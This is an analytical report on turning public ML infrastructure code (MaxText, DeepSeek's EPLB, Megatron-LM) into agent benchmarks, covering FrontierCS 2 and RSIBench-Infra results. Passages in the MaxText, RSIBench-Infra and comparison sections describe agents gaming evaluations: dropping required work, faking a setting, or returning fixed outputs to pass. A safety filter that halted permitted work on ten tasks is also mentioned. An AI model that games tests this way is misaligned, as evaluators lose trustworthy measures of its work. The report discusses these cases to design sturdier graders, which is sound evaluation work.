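Many of Google's announced MaxText updates add support for a new model, such as Llama 4, GPT-OSS or DeepSeek V4 Flash. MaxText's contributor guide divides this work into three parts: comparing the model's design with what the library already supports, writing the missing features and checking the result. These changes make good evaluation tasks because a solution can be checked without relying on the tests that came with the change. A task builder can load the published weights into both MaxText and the developer's original implementation,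 give them the same text and compare the outputs.

These tasks mostly test whether an agent can reproduce a published design. This work is useful to Google's cloud customers, but it provides little evidence about how Google's researchers develop a new architecture. An agent may also copy from another open implementation of the same model. Real engineers do this too, so the task builder has to decide whether to allow it.

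A long reorganisation complicates MaxText's history. Google proposed it in July 2025, moved the code into a `src` folder in September and announced the new structure in February 2026. In April it removed the old commands for post-training. The main program's folder changed from `MaxText` to `src/MaxText` and then to `src/maxtext`. Anyone building tasks who selects pull requests by size, as Deng and colleagues did for InfraDev, could pick up changes that only move thousands of lines. An agent trained on a later layout may also look for files in the wrong place.

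Google tests every pull request on TPUs, which few outsiders have, but one of the tests needs only the compiler. MaxText's *HLO Graph Diff Verification Testing* describes how this test compiles a training job and writes out the result in HLO, the form in which XLA represents a program's operations. The test then compares this text with a stored copy. If an engineer has only tidied the code, the two should be identical.

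A builder could use the same test to grade an agent that reorganises code. As with torchtitan's equality tests, she should compile the code before and after the patch on her own machine and compare the two programs, since a small difference in library versions can change the output. The test doesn't suit new features, because two correct solutions can compile to different programs.

### Vocabulary tiling as a task

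Pull request 2242, which copybara-service merged in September 2025, would make a manageable task. It concerns the last layer of a language model, which gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for each token. With 8,192 tokens, a vocabulary of 256,000 entries and four bytes per logit, the logits take up 8.4 GB.

NuojCheng's change divides the tokens into groups, or tiles. For each tile, the program computes the logits, loss and gradients, then discards the logits before starting the next. With eight tiles, it needs about 1 GB for logits at any time. The loss and gradients are sums over tokens, so tiling should not change the results, apart from rounding.

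NuojCheng replaced the proposed code at least 18 times during the review, and only the final version was added to the main history, as a single commit. The reviewers' comments are still public, but a builder may not be able to recover every version the comments refer to.

The pull request clearly explains its purpose and method, but the design document and speed measurements are on Google's internal network. The task description would need to name the new `num_vocab_tiling` setting and any functions the tests call. The builder could make the task harder by asking for lower memory use without explaining how tiling works.

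The official tests compare the loss and the gradient of the embedding table, which holds a vector for each vocabulary entry, with and without tiling. They allow differences of up to 1% and cover several kinds of parallelism. The builder should check where the test file is, because NuojCheng opened the pull request before the move to `src` and merged it afterwards.

None of the tests that NuojCheng lists under correctness measures memory, so an agent could add the setting, ignore its value and still pass. InfraDev's probe is designed to catch a similar problem, a false offloading option. A hidden probe could compile the training step with one tile and with eight, then compare the temporary memory that XLA reports. A second probe could compare the gradients of all the model's parameters.

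In review, a colleague noticed a weakness that neither probe would find. NuojCheng had defined the same function three times in a file that contained three versions of the model's main class, only one of which MaxText used. NuojCheng agreed to remove the extra copies. An agent that left them in would pass every test, so to judge the patch's quality, the builder would need a person or another model to read it.

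These tasks could run on cheap hardware. The memory probe needs only the compiler, and JAX can treat one CPU as several devices, which may be enough for the parallelism tests if they don't depend on TPU kernels.

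## Tasks built from released code without its commit history

Replaying a change such as MaxText's pull request 2242 requires an earlier version of the code, which a snapshot release may not contain. For example, DeepSeek's expert-parallel load balancer (EPLB), released in February 2025, is a single Python file. In *Code Review*, Wanyu Zhang (2025) counted about 160 lines in the file and found no explanation of the method outside the README.

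An evaluator can still make tasks from the finished program in two ways. In a removal task, she deletes a component, asks an agent to write it again and keeps the deleted code as the reference. In an optimisation task, she gives the agent the complete program and asks the agent to improve it, for example by making it faster. EPLB suits both methods because simple arithmetic is enough to check its output.

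### How EPLB spreads experts over GPUs

EPLB copies busy experts so that the other GPUs spend less time waiting for the busiest GPU. It starts from an estimate of each expert's load, usually based on recent traffic. Each GPU has a fixed number of slots, and each slot holds one copy of an expert. The program works in three steps.

1. **Assign groups to nodes.** Some models arrange their experts in groups. EPLB gives each node the same number of groups and keeps the nodes' total loads similar.
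2. **Copy busy experts.** It gives each spare slot to the expert with the highest load per copy at that point.
3. **Place the copies on GPUs.** It sorts the copies from the heaviest load to the lightest and puts each on the least-loaded GPU with a free slot.

The program takes the first step only if the groups divide evenly among the nodes, according to vLLM's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB)*. Otherwise, it treats all the experts as one pool. *EPLB visualization*, a copy of DeepSeek's README, recommends the grouped version for prefilling on fewer GPUs and the single pool for decoding on more GPUs.

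Suppose four experts, A to D, have loads of 60, 20, 12 and 8, and two GPUs have room for two experts each. The best arrangement puts A and D on one GPU, for a load of 68, and B and C on the other, for a load of 32. If each GPU gets a third slot, the first spare slot goes to A, whose two copies then handle 30 each. That is still more than B's 20, so A gets the second spare slot too. EPLB then places the six copies as follows.

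| Copy | Load | GPU 1 total | GPU 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 12 | 52 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 52 | 48 |

The highest load falls from 68 to 52, close to the average of 50. The balance factor, which is the average load divided by the highest, rises from 0.74 to 0.96.

For a removal task, a builder could delete the copying step, the placement step or both, but keep `rebalance_experts`, the function that other programs call. The tests should not require DeepSeek's exact placement, since swapping the two GPUs' contents would work equally well. They could check that every expert has at least one copy and that no GPU has too many copies, then compare the balance factor with DeepSeek's on loads the agent hasn't seen. The builder would also have to keep vLLM off the agent's machine, because the code in vLLM's *rebalance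 algo* is adapted from EPLB.

### An automated search for a faster EPLB

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2025) used EPLB for an optimisation task in *Barbarians at the Gate*. They ran OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly prompts language models to improve a piece of code, measures each new version and includes some earlier versions in later prompts. The search started from DeepSeek's public code and used two small Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, for up to 300 rounds. It took about five hours and cost less than $10. A 168-line simulator tested each version on changing loads based on two public datasets, and the score weighted the balance factor and running time equally.

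The team also had access to an unpublished load balancer from an unnamed frontier lab. This allows a comparison between public code and a developer's internal code for the same job, which outsiders can rarely make. The team repeated the experiment in *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) with newer models and several search programs. The table gives the average time each version took to calculate a new placement.

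| Version | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's public code | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| Unpublished frontier-lab code | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Code found by the search | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |

All the versions had a balance factor of about 0.66. In the October test, the unpublished code was about 28 times as fast as DeepSeek's public code, and the discovered code was 5.3 times as fast as the unpublished code. Cheng and colleagues give this last figure as 5.0 in their text and 2 in their summary table, and they don't explain the difference.

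DeepSeek's public code is slow because a Python loop places one copy at a time and searches the GPUs for each. The frontier lab's engineers replaced the loop with a zigzag. Their program sorts the copies by load and deals them out to the GPUs in order, then in reverse, then in order again. PyTorch can do this for all the copies at once. In the example above, GPU 1 would get the first, fourth and fifth copies, and the loads would again be 52 and 48.

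The zigzag uses only the order of the loads, not their sizes, so it can balance them less evenly than DeepSeek's method. For six copies with loads of 40, 15, 14, 13, 12 and 6, the zigzag puts a load of 65 on the busier of two GPUs, while DeepSeek's method puts 58 there. EPLB copies busy experts before placing them, which makes the loads more even and may be why the two methods did equally well in the simulator.

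OpenEvolve found the zigzag without access to the unpublished code. At first, the pattern sometimes made the balance worse. The large improvement came when the search applied it at several stages of the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues argue that the models are very unlikely to have seen the frontier lab's version in training.

The December result, a 1.51 ms version with a 13-fold speedup, appears to be a particularly good one from a search that often did worse. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that ShinkaEvolve, the search program that found it, averaged 0.118 with one model and 0.120 with another, over three runs each. Both scores are slightly below the 0.127 for the best human-written code.

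#### What the times leave open

The comparison shows that at least one developer had a much faster load balancer than DeepSeek's public one. It does not show whether DeepSeek used the public version in its own service or a faster one that it never released.

DeepSeek also may not have needed a faster version. If a service recalculates its placement every ten minutes, 540 ms is less than 0.1% of that interval, and a CPU can do the calculation while the GPUs keep serving users. The saving matters more to a system that rebalances every few seconds.

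The new code wouldn't reduce the time that GPUs spend waiting for one another, either. The search didn't improve the balance factor of 0.66, which means that the busiest GPU has about 1.5 times the average load. The search covered several ways of choosing which experts to copy, but they rarely raised the score.

A builder could instead ask agents to improve the balance. *TopoEP* (2026) reports a test with 32 GPUs and 640 experts, in which the busiest GPU had 8.39 times the average load without balancing. EPLB reduced this to 2.88 times with four spare slots per GPU, and the paper's own method reached 1.30 times with two spare slots per GPU. *FreeBalance* (2026) reports that EPLB relies on past traffic and can lag when users suddenly switch tasks. Both papers promote competing methods, so a builder should measure EPLB's balance again before using it as a baseline.

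She should also test several kinds of traffic. *ISER-MoE* (2026) measured how unevenly DeepSeek-V4-Pro's router loads eight GPUs before any balancing. The imbalance ratio averaged 1.69 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 1.40 to 1.45 on four other workloads. GSM8K was one of the two datasets in Cheng and colleagues' simulator, so an algorithm that does well on it may gain less on other traffic.

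EPLB has since become a common test for search programs, which makes new scores harder to interpret. *SeaEvo* (2026) has a model try to improve both the balance and the running time of vLLM's version. *PACEvolve++* (2026) uses a similar task, and its prompts include the current best solution. The zigzag has also been public since October 2025, so a newer model that produces it may be reproducing it from its training data.

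### FrontierCS 2: restoring what a paper contributed

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply the removal method to published research code. For 47 of the benchmark's 48 tasks, they took the code that came with a paper and deleted the part that implemented the paper's main idea. The other task is an original cryptography problem. An agent has five hours to rewrite the missing part, and it has to do better than the original code.

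One task uses SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster by computing only part of the attention step exactly. Mang and colleagues deleted the attention class and three of its routines. The rest of the program still calls the missing functions, so the agent can see their names and where they belong. To pass, the agent's version must run in at most 96% of the original's time and keep three measures of image quality within narrow limits.

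The agent can submit patches as it works. A separate program, the judge, returns each patch's score on a development set. At the end, the agent chooses one patch, which the judge tests on a set that includes new cases. The agent never sees the judge's tests, and it cannot download the original code because its machine has no internet access. A run passes only if the final patch meets the threshold for every measure in every final test.

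Twelve agents attempted each task once. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and no other agent passed half. On 16 of the tasks, every agent failed.

A failed run can still improve on the original in some ways. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and produced videos that were on average closer to the result of full attention. It failed because two clips missed a limit on image quality. A passing run can also have a drawback that the tests don't measure. In a task on circuits that schedule network packets, Claude Opus 5.5's circuit received the highest score but was the largest of those that passed.

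Mang and colleagues' list of sources includes no infrastructure code from DeepSeek and nothing from Megatron-LM, torchtitan or MaxText. The nearest task is Continuum, in which an agent modifies vLLM to schedule requests from other agents. Some of the papers have authors from AI developers. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, is an author of the paper behind the DyT task, but that task concerns a component of a model rather than the software that trains or serves it. The 58% is therefore weak evidence of how agents would do on a frontier developer's infrastructure, although someone building tasks could use the same method on DeepGEMM or EPLB.

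Grading can use more compute than the attempt. On Continuum, an agent may use five hours of H100 time for its own experiments, but the judge may use up to 192 GPU-hours to score its submissions.

### RSIBench-Infra: making a working system faster

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the optimisation method to complete training and inference systems. The team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, built 20 tasks from official recipes, the settings and commands that software projects publish for running a particular model. Sixteen tasks concern inference, mostly with vLLM or SGLang, and four concern training. The largest tasks use 32 accelerators.

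An agent has eight hours to make the system faster and may change almost any of its software, including settings, libraries and kernels. It submits its changes as a package, which Wu and colleagues install on a fresh copy of the system. They measure the speed from a separate machine that never loads the agent's code.

Every submission also has to pass a quality check. For example, a modified language model must answer test questions about as well as before, and a modified video model must produce nearly the same frames. A language model also reviews the changes for cheating. In one speech task, ByteDance's own model, Seed Evolving, removed a step that discourages repetition. The speech was still clear enough to pass, but the submission received zero for breaking the rules.

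Of the 130 results, 86 (66.2%) were more than 1.10 times as fast as the baseline. GPT-6 Astra passed this threshold on 16 of the 20 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.33. Claude Opus 5.5 passed it on eight of the ten tasks for which it has scores. The service's safety filter stopped its work on the other ten, and Wu and colleagues excluded them, so its success rate is 80%, the same as Astra's. Counting them as failures would lower it to 40%.

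Wu and colleagues could not confirm any new optimisation in seven of the 86 faster results. Without those seven, the share falls to 61%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

#### The training tasks

The table lists the four training tasks. A step here includes all the work in one round of training, such as generating answers in reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues estimated the highest speed the hardware would allow.

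| Task | GPUs | Baseline, steps per hour | Estimated limit | Baseline as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on maths, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, MiMo-7B | 8 | 1,472 | 2,228 | 66% |
| Training Qwen3-8B to imitate Qwen3-32B | 16 | 53.8 | 78.8 | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning with images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 61% |

The first two tasks use Megatron for training, so agents could work on NVIDIA's code as part of a larger system. The other two use PyTorch's FSDP.

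Wu and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for training, but their other figures suggest that it was harder than inference. Only seven of the 14 submissions that changed how training used memory or stored its state passed the 1.10 threshold, compared with 22 of the 23 that introduced or adjusted speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, an inference engine guesses several tokens using little compute and then checks them together.

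Agents also broke training more often than inference. Three of the 26 training results failed the quality check, compared with one of the 104 inference results. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, for instance, made the fine-tuning task run 1.25 times as fast but scored zero because its result failed the check.

For three of the tasks, the quality check repeats up to 64 updates on fixed data. At every update, the loss must be within 2% of the original and the size of the gradient within 15%. Reinforcement learning with images has a longer list of checks. These tests can catch a missing calculation, but not a fault like Nemotron 3 Ultra's, which appeared only after trillions of tokens.

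#### Weak and strong baselines

The official recipes leave very different room for improvement. GLM-5.2 on 32 Huawei chips starts at 2% of its estimated maximum speed, while LingBot World 2.0, which generates interactive video, starts at 70%. In principle, an agent could make the first 51 times as fast and the second 1.4 times as fast. Some gains came from turning on settings that the recipe had left off. On GLM-5.2, for example, Kimi K3 turned on the replay of recorded operations during decoding.

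Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that takes the limit into account:

score = (b − m) / ((a − m) + (b − m))

Here b is the baseline's time for a fixed amount of work, a is the time after the agent's changes and m is the shortest time the hardware allows. The baseline scores 0.5 and a system that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If an agent makes both systems 1.2 times as fast, it scores 0.55 on GLM-5.2 and 0.69 on LingBot World. The score is fairer than comparing speedups alone, but it depends on estimated limits that real software may never reach.

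### Compared with replaying a merged change

InfraDev's tasks come from work that developers wanted done, whereas the benchmark builder chooses the work in removal and optimisation tasks. The table compares the three methods.

| | Replaying a merged change | Removing a component | Optimising working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent has to do | Add a feature or fix to an earlier version | Rewrite a part whose place and purpose are already settled | Find what makes the program slow and improve it |
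| Effect of weak original code | Small, if the tests check only behaviour | The reference is easy to beat | Large speedups are easy to achieve |
| Main ways to cheat | Find the merged change, or pass the tests without the promised effect | Remember or find the deleted code | Skip necessary work, reduce precision or tune for the test data |

A removal task can be easier to design a solution for than the original engineers' task was, because the surrounding code already fits the missing part and its function names and data formats give clues. In a pre-change snapshot, the agent may also have to change the surrounding code, although InfraDev's detailed prompts reduce this difference.

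Optimisation tasks give the agent more freedom. Like an engineer, it has to measure the program and decide for itself whether to change a setting or write a new kernel. But it doesn't have to work out what the program should do, because the existing code does it.

The methods also need different protection against cheating. With the removal method, an agent could copy the original code, but FrontierCS 2 makes this less useful by requiring some improvement. If an agent reproduced SVG-EAR's deleted code exactly from memory, the result would still be too slow to pass. With the optimisation method, a builder has to check that the program still does all its work. If EPLB's score gives equal weight to speed and balance, an agent could ignore the loads and return the same placement every time. It would get nearly full marks for speed and lose marks only for poor balance. A builder could prevent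 this by setting a minimum balance factor on unseen loads and comparing running times only among the versions that reach it.

EPLB also shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. An agent that produced the 19.6 ms version would appear to have made DeepSeek's public code 28 times as fast, but it would only have matched existing work by engineers at another developer. Most builders have no unpublished code to compare with. They could instead have an experienced engineer spend a day improving the public version and use the result as a second baseline.

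## What the repositories show of internal practice, and what their histories leave out

Whichever method they use to build tasks, evaluators also have to judge how closely the public code resembles what its developer runs in private. The table compares the four developers on this and on what their code offers task builders.

| | DeepSeek's libraries | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM | Meta's torchtitan | Google's MaxText |
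|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of repository | Snapshot releases, with some public development afterwards | Mirrored until late 2025, mainly public-first since | Public-first | Close to public-first, with a private step before merging |
| What the developer says about internal use | "Battle-tested in production" | Pre-training software for Nemotron 3 Ultra | "Production-ready", but Meta names no model of its own | Reference code for customers; Google's reports on Gemini name JAX and Pathways |
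| Other evidence | SGLang runs the kernels | Old merge messages cite an internal repository; other teams train large models with it | A team outside Meta trained a 400-billion-parameter model with it | NVIDIA packages it for GPUs; researchers at Meta built on it |
| How finely the history divides the work | Whole libraries and very large merges, plus smaller outside contributions | Individual pull requests, with public review since the move | Individual pull requests, though large projects span several | Individual pull requests, with some design documents kept private |
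| What grading needs | From one GPU to four eight-GPU nodes | Often several GPUs, plus hidden probes | A matching PyTorch build and up to eight GPUs | Often only a CPU and the compiler; TPUs to measure speed |

Other teams have adopted the code, which shows that it works, but nobody outside the four companies appears to have confirmed that any of the four runs the version it published. Only DeepSeek and NVIDIA say they use the code for their main models.

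The repositories with the most useful histories mostly come from developers with weak claims that their public code reflects internal practice. Torchtitan and MaxText have reviewed pull requests of manageable size, but nothing public links them to the training of Llama or Gemini. DeepSeek has a strong claim, but its repositories' histories contain little that a task builder can use. Since December 2025, Megatron-LM has come closest to offering both a useful history and a strong claim.

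### Same authors, same hardware, same problems

The argument for using this code is that no better public stand-in for developers' internal code exists. Engineers at frontier developers wrote it for the chips they use, to solve problems that arise in training and serving large models. None of this is true of the Python projects in SWE-bench.

The premise that the people who write the open-source code also work on the developer's main models holds well for NVIDIA, where two of the original Megatron engineers also worked on Nemotron 3, and for DeepSeek, whose founder is one of DualPipe's three named developers. It holds less well for Meta and Google, where one team can build open-source tools while another trains the main models. It also holds less well as a project ages, because outside engineers and AI models write more of the code.

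The hardware premise holds for the four developers but not for every company an evaluator might care about. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI describes a test in which agents write kernels for its own "first-party hardware". The agents have to work out the limits of an unfamiliar chip, so DeepGEMM's adjustments for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs would help little.

Even where the chips match, the number used usually differs. Torchtitan's published speed tests used at most 512 GPUs, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000. Benchmarks use even fewer, and only 20 of the 36 tasks in InfraDev need more than one GPU, according to Deng and colleagues.

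The premise about problems has the broadest support. Every developer of a large mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens to experts, balance the load among them and divide matrices across chips. But some developers solve the same problem much better than others. For example, DeepSeek's public load balancer and a frontier lab's unpublished one differ 28-fold in speed.

### A selected and edited sample

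The opposing argument is that developers choose and edit the code they publish, so it may not resemble the code they keep private. DeepSeek, for instance, withheld its inference engine partly because the engine depended on internal infrastructure. Code that is easy to separate from a company's other systems is also easy to describe and test, and agents may do better on it than on the code that connects those systems. InfraDev's most common failures, in which new code did not fit the program around it, would be a greater problem in a codebase with many internal dependencies.

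Selection could also make public tasks harder than private ones. Megatron-LM supports many customers' models, so a new feature may affect more files there than in a private framework built for one model. An agent inside a company may also have information that a public benchmark cannot supply. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to proprietary codebases and training infrastructure. Such an agent might be able to read the design document behind a change or ask to see last week's logs. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that public scores are always too high.

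Both arguments can be right, because the first compares this code with other public code and the second compares it with private code. Together they support choosing Megatron-LM tasks over SWE-bench tasks, but not assuming that an agent that scores 50% on Megatron-LM would also score 50% on OpenAI's training framework. Converting one score into the other would require scores for the same agent on both codebases.

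#### What OpenAI and Anthropic have released

The sample also leaves out two of the companies whose progress evaluators most want to follow. One is OpenAI, which does not appear to have released the software that trains or serves its main models. Its closest release accompanies gpt-oss, two models whose weights it published in August 2025. The repository contains reference code for running the models, including a plain PyTorch version, a faster one and one for Apple's chips. OpenAI describes this code as largely educational, whereas DeepSeek calls its own "battle-tested". OpenAI accepts few contributions beyond bug fixes and does not expect anyone to use the code in production, so an evaluator who built tasks from it would learn little about the software on OpenAI's own servers.

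OpenAI released a more substantial public project, Triton, in 2021. Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels, and other developers use it widely. Its long history of reviewed changes could supply tasks about compilers and kernels, but not about running a training job.

Anthropic does not appear to have released any code for training or serving Claude. Its public software includes tools for connecting models to other programs and for auditing the models' behaviour. Its closest release to infrastructure work is an old hiring test for performance engineers, published in January 2026, which asked applicants to speed up a program for a simulated accelerator. Anthropic had stopped using the test because Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as the best applicants within the time limit. The simulator makes the test easy to grade, but Anthropic designed the test for hiring, and it has no history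 of real changes.

Business models may explain this pattern. NVIDIA and Google sell the chips or computing time that their frameworks run on, Meta started PyTorch, and DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models that nobody else can run, so they have less reason to help others train or serve models. If this explanation is right, the gap is unlikely to close by itself, and the companies in the sample will keep differing from those outside it.

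### What engineers do before a pull request

Even a public-first repository records only what engineers decided to propose. Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering. A merged pull request comes midway through this process, after someone has chosen the idea and often after several failed attempts.

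#### Failed experiments

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that engineers deliberately interrupted the company's training jobs 9,582 times, mainly to change the code for better performance or to test new configurations. Some of this trial and error may have led to commits, but an engineer has little reason to open a pull request for a setting that made training slower.

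Public histories do contain a few failed changes that developers merged and later reverted. But a benchmark such as InfraDev leaves these out, since they would make poor reference patches. An agent can therefore score well without having to recognise that an idea is not working.

#### The choice of what to work on

The engineers' priorities are also hard to recover. Deng and colleagues write that vLLM merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, about 64 a day. The commit history shows which changes people made, but not which ones they rejected or how much the rejected changes would have helped.

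Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. To test this kind of judgement on training software, evaluators would need a measured result for the winning idea and the missing result for the losing one. They could instead ask an agent to rank a repository's open issues and compare its ranking with what the developers did next, but this would reward agreement with the developers even when they had chosen badly.

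#### Private requests

The reason for a change may be private even when the code and review are public. MaxText's pull request 2242 links to a design document that only Google employees can open, and one Flax change needed a fix after it broke internal tests. An outsider can reproduce the edit without knowing who needed it or what other code it had to work with.

Suppose a research team needs to reduce a training run's memory use so that the run can start on Monday on the machines the team already has. An engineer could redesign how the program stores activations, which would take two weeks, or recompute more of them, which would make the program 5% slower. She chooses recomputation and opens a pull request titled "Add recomputation for attention". An agent given a task built from this pull request would have to add recomputation, but would not have to make the harder decision of whether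 to accept a slower program in order to meet the deadline.

### Two records of large training runs

Engineers also spend time keeping large training runs going, and little of this work leads to a commit. Meta has published two useful records of it, both now several years old.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of pre-training in which the job stopped 466 times. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 58.7% to GPU problems. The job still spent more than 90% of the time training effectively, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average. Automated tools handled nearly all the unexpected interruptions with little human help.

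Small benchmarks would almost never produce such failures. Llama 3's job ran on 16,384 GPUs and averaged one unexpected interruption for every 2,100 GPU-days. At that rate, an eight-GPU machine would have one about every nine months. A full set of 36 InfraDev runs uses at most 30 GPU-days, so an agent would have only about a 1.4% chance of meeting even one such interruption.

Some changes in training speed have causes entirely outside the code. Meta found that speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because higher temperatures around midday affected how fast the GPUs ran. An engineer who merged a change in the morning and saw a 2% slowdown at noon could easily blame the change. To find the real cause, she would need speed measurements from several days and some knowledge of conditions in the data centre, neither of which is in a repository.

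The second record is the logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022. Meta published the training code and the notes its engineers kept during the run. The notes cover decisions that a commit history probably would not explain. When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler optimizer, saw that progress had stalled and switched back.

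OPT's engineers had far less help from automation than Llama 3's, and their training run was interrupted more often for its size. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that Meta recorded over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs. That is more than five times Llama 3's rate per GPU, although those two weeks may have been unusually bad.

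More recent figures suggest that hardware has become more reliable but jobs have grown. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, Llama 3 had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate of 2.3, the newer job would still have stopped about nine times a day because it used more servers.

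The same paper describes 37 interruptions that were much harder to explain. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

### Turning a record into a task

A search for faulty servers could make a good task, because the answer is a short list that an evaluator can check. To explain the method, take a job on 512 GPUs with 8-way tensor, 16-way data and 4-way pipeline parallelism. Suppose the program numbers the GPUs from zero and places them in this order:

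GPU number = t + 8d + 128p

The GPU's position in its tensor-parallel group is t, its data-parallel copy is numbered d, and its pipeline stage is p. If an invalid value first appears at t = 3, d = 12 and p = 2, it came from GPU 3 + 96 + 256 = 355. With eight GPUs per server, that GPU is in server 44. The engineers in the 2026 paper likewise traced the affected part of the model to the server that held it.

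The source of the invalid value is hard to find because one bad value spreads to every copy of the model once the GPUs average their gradients. The agent would need logs from each GPU, with times precise enough to show which one failed first. The builder would also need a record of which parts of the model ran on which servers, the version of the code that was running and a confirmed list of faulty machines, and would have to remove everything the engineers wrote after they found the cause.

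Logs may not be enough to diagnose intermittent faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a GPU that silently computed wrong values. Engineers could not reproduce the error reliably and needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines. An agent with only the logs could not run those tests. The task's builder could record the results in advance and reveal each one when the agent asks, but would have to predict which tests a sensible agent might request.

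The OPT logbook could also be the basis for another kind of task, in which an agent sees a diverging loss and decides what to do. The builder would need the checkpoint, the optimizer's state, the settings and the order of the training data. She could not just reward the choice that Meta's engineers made, since a different one might have worked as well or better. To compare the two, she would have to continue the run with each. One hour of the original job takes 992 GPU-hours, more than the 720 that all 36 InfraDev runs combined can use.

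A smaller model would need less compute but might not fail in the same way. A talk about building OPT-175B at the engineering conference @Scale covered the limits of transferring results from small experiments and the numerical instabilities that can appear midway through training. OpenAI has an evaluation in which an agent speeds up the training of a small language model on one H100. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that success on this evaluation does not show that an agent can design and operate training runs at frontier scale.

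OpenAI has tried to turn its own difficult investigations into evaluation tasks. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consisted of 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. Models received material from the original work, such as code, logs and experiment data, and had to explain the cause. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported that the highest score so far was 8.33%, by GPT-5.2-Codex. It later found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, which makes that score hard to interpret. An outsider working from a published logbook would also lack OpenAI's access to the original records and the people involved.

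### Private tasks and public solutions

Evaluations built from a company's own pull requests include much that public histories lack. In the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI presents its pull-request evaluation as a way to measure progress towards automating the job of an OpenAI research engineer. Agents work in OpenAI's repositories, with the internal modules and conventions that a developer would remove before publication. The employees who write the prompts can also first find out why a colleague made a change. The internal debugging evaluation that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 goes further, because its tasks are real bugs that researchers had to track down. It also includes six tasks in which a model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. But the pull-request tasks begin after someone has decided which change to make,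 so they test that decision no better than tasks built from public histories do.

Another advantage of private tasks is that other companies' models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. Public solutions can enter a model's training data through the repository, its many copies, or articles that explain the change. An evaluator can look for this by comparing an agent's results on changes merged before and after its training cutoff. If the agent resolves 12 of 20 older tasks and 8 of 20 newer ones, memory may have helped, but the newer tasks may be harder, and luck alone could easily produce a gap that size. General familiarity with Megatron-LM is less of a problem, because a human engineer would have it too. Hidden tests can also enter training data. Deng and colleagues plan to release InfraDev publicly, after which later models may train on its prompts and probes as well as the original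 pull requests.
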